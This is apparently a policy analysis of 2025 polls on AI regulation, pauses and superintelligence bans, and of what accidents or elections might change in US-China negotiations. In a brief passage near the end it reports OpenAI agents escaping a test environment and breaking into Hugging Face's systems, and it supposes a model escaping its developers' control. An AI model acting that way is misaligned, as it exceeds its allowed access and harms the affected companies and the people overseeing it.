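Several large polls from 2025 are relevant to a pause, a ban or international rules on AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, published *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). YouGov polled Britons for ControlAI, which wants superintelligence banned. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, ran the widest survey, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The questions below are paraphrases.

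| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 American adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
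| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | About 2,300 British adults | Should developers have to prove that systems are safe before release? | 87% yes |
| The same | The same | Should the law forbid developing AI smarter than humans? | 60% yes |
| Melbourne and KPMG, winter 2024–25 | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | Is there a need for international laws on AI? | 76% yes |

Majorities this large are rare in American politics, and Gallup at least mentioned a downside in its question. All of these polls predate the resignations, accidents and company slowdowns of September 2026, so support may well be higher now.

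But the answers depend a great deal on the question. In the same poll, Britons' support for requiring proof of safety was 27 points higher than their support for a ban. The two laws would have the same effect if no developer could prove that a superhuman system is safe, but requiring proof sounds more like a food standard than a prohibition. The American figure of 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety with people who never want it, so it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban.

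Support also depends on the arguments included in the survey question. In 2023, YouGov told Americans that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and about 60% supported one. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk*, told respondents that some experts favoured a pause and others opposed it, and found 51% support. Wording also seemed to affect polls on a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor eventually vetoed. Campaigners for the bill found large majorities in favour, whereas the state's chamber of commerce, which mentioned fines on small start-ups and orders from bureaucrats in its question, found more opposition than support.

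A fair poll question about an agreement to slow industrial growth would have to mention that people might give up growth, that most of them might lose their jobs without an agreement, and that China might cheat. None of the polls in the table asked such a question, and it's hard to guess how people would answer. People who doubt that this growth is possible would think they were giving up nothing.

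Public opinion in China may be less favourable to limits. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. The true gap is probably smaller, because the online survey's Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population. Chinese leaders don't face elections over AI, but they do worry about unrest, so they have less reason to restrict a technology the public likes.

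Support in a poll can also be shallow. Someone can want AI slowed and still vote on prices or immigration, and a senator has little to fear from voters like that. Popular measures can stall even without a two-thirds rule, as they have in Britain. Almost two years after YouGov found 87% in favour of a safety law, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. The safety law was the most popular measure in the poll, but it now has to wait for international principles, which are the least likely measure to be adopted because they depend on Washington and Beijing.

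### How likely people think an agreement is

Few people have estimated the chance of a binding agreement on AI. *AI 2040* comes closest, with most of its authors giving its plan a 3% to 15% chance. That plan is very specific, so the chance of some binding agreement must be higher. A treaty on reporting incidents, or one that kept advanced AI out of the hands of terrorists, would be binding without slowing industrial expansion.

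Two outside experts were cautious about the prospects for joint action, though neither was predicting what would happen after a disaster. Before the Washington summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but also unnecessary at that stage, since the leaders only had to acknowledge a shared risk, which they roughly did. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said afterwards that both countries wanted to avoid catastrophe, but their belief in AI's competitive value made aggressive joint action very difficult.

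### What an accident or an election could change

The obstacles differ in how long they are likely to last. The entries in this table are judgements.

| Obstacle | Could a serious accident remove it? | Could an election? |
|---|---|---|
| The president opposes international rules | Possibly | Yes, from January 2029 |
| Voters support limits but rank them low | Yes | Only if AI is already a leading issue |
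| 34 senators can block a treaty | Perhaps for a year or two | Unlikely |
| The next president can withdraw | No | No |
| China refuses permanent second place | Only if it fears AI more than inferiority | No |
| Inspectors can't check military sites discreetly | No | No |
| Slower growth is costly | No, though the cost may seem worth paying | No |

Fear can push rival governments to cooperate, but some agreements still take years. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communication line and agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They did not agree to limit the number of long-range missiles until 1972. A comparable shock might lead governments to define and staff the incident channel within months. A limit on something both countries were building would take much longer if they moved as slowly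 as their predecessors.

The response would also depend on the kind of accident. If a model escaped its developers' control and did great damage, voters would probably demand limits on training and on what AI systems may do on their own, but they would have no obvious reason to cap the number of factory robots. Mass unemployment would be a better reason for a cap, but it builds up gradually, and by the time it was severe, robots would already be doing much of the work. An attack that one country blamed on the other's AI could end the talks.

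The accidents of 2026 have so far led to apologies and voluntary pauses. Besides the Australian break-in, 卢 describes OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNN also reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because a chatbot misidentified its cargo, but an officer checked in time. Events like these may have helped to produce the September agreement on a channel, but they were evidently not frightening enough to produce anything further.

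An election could change the American position faster than anything except a disaster. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and *AI 2040* describes the next president making China an offer that year. A new president could begin talks at once and direct officials to stop opposing rules at the G20 and the United Nations, but would still face the Senate, China's demand for parity and the problem of military sites. If the amount of new AI capacity kept doubling every nine months until then, companies would be adding it about seven times as fast as they are now, and negotiators would be asking them to stop a much larger buildout.
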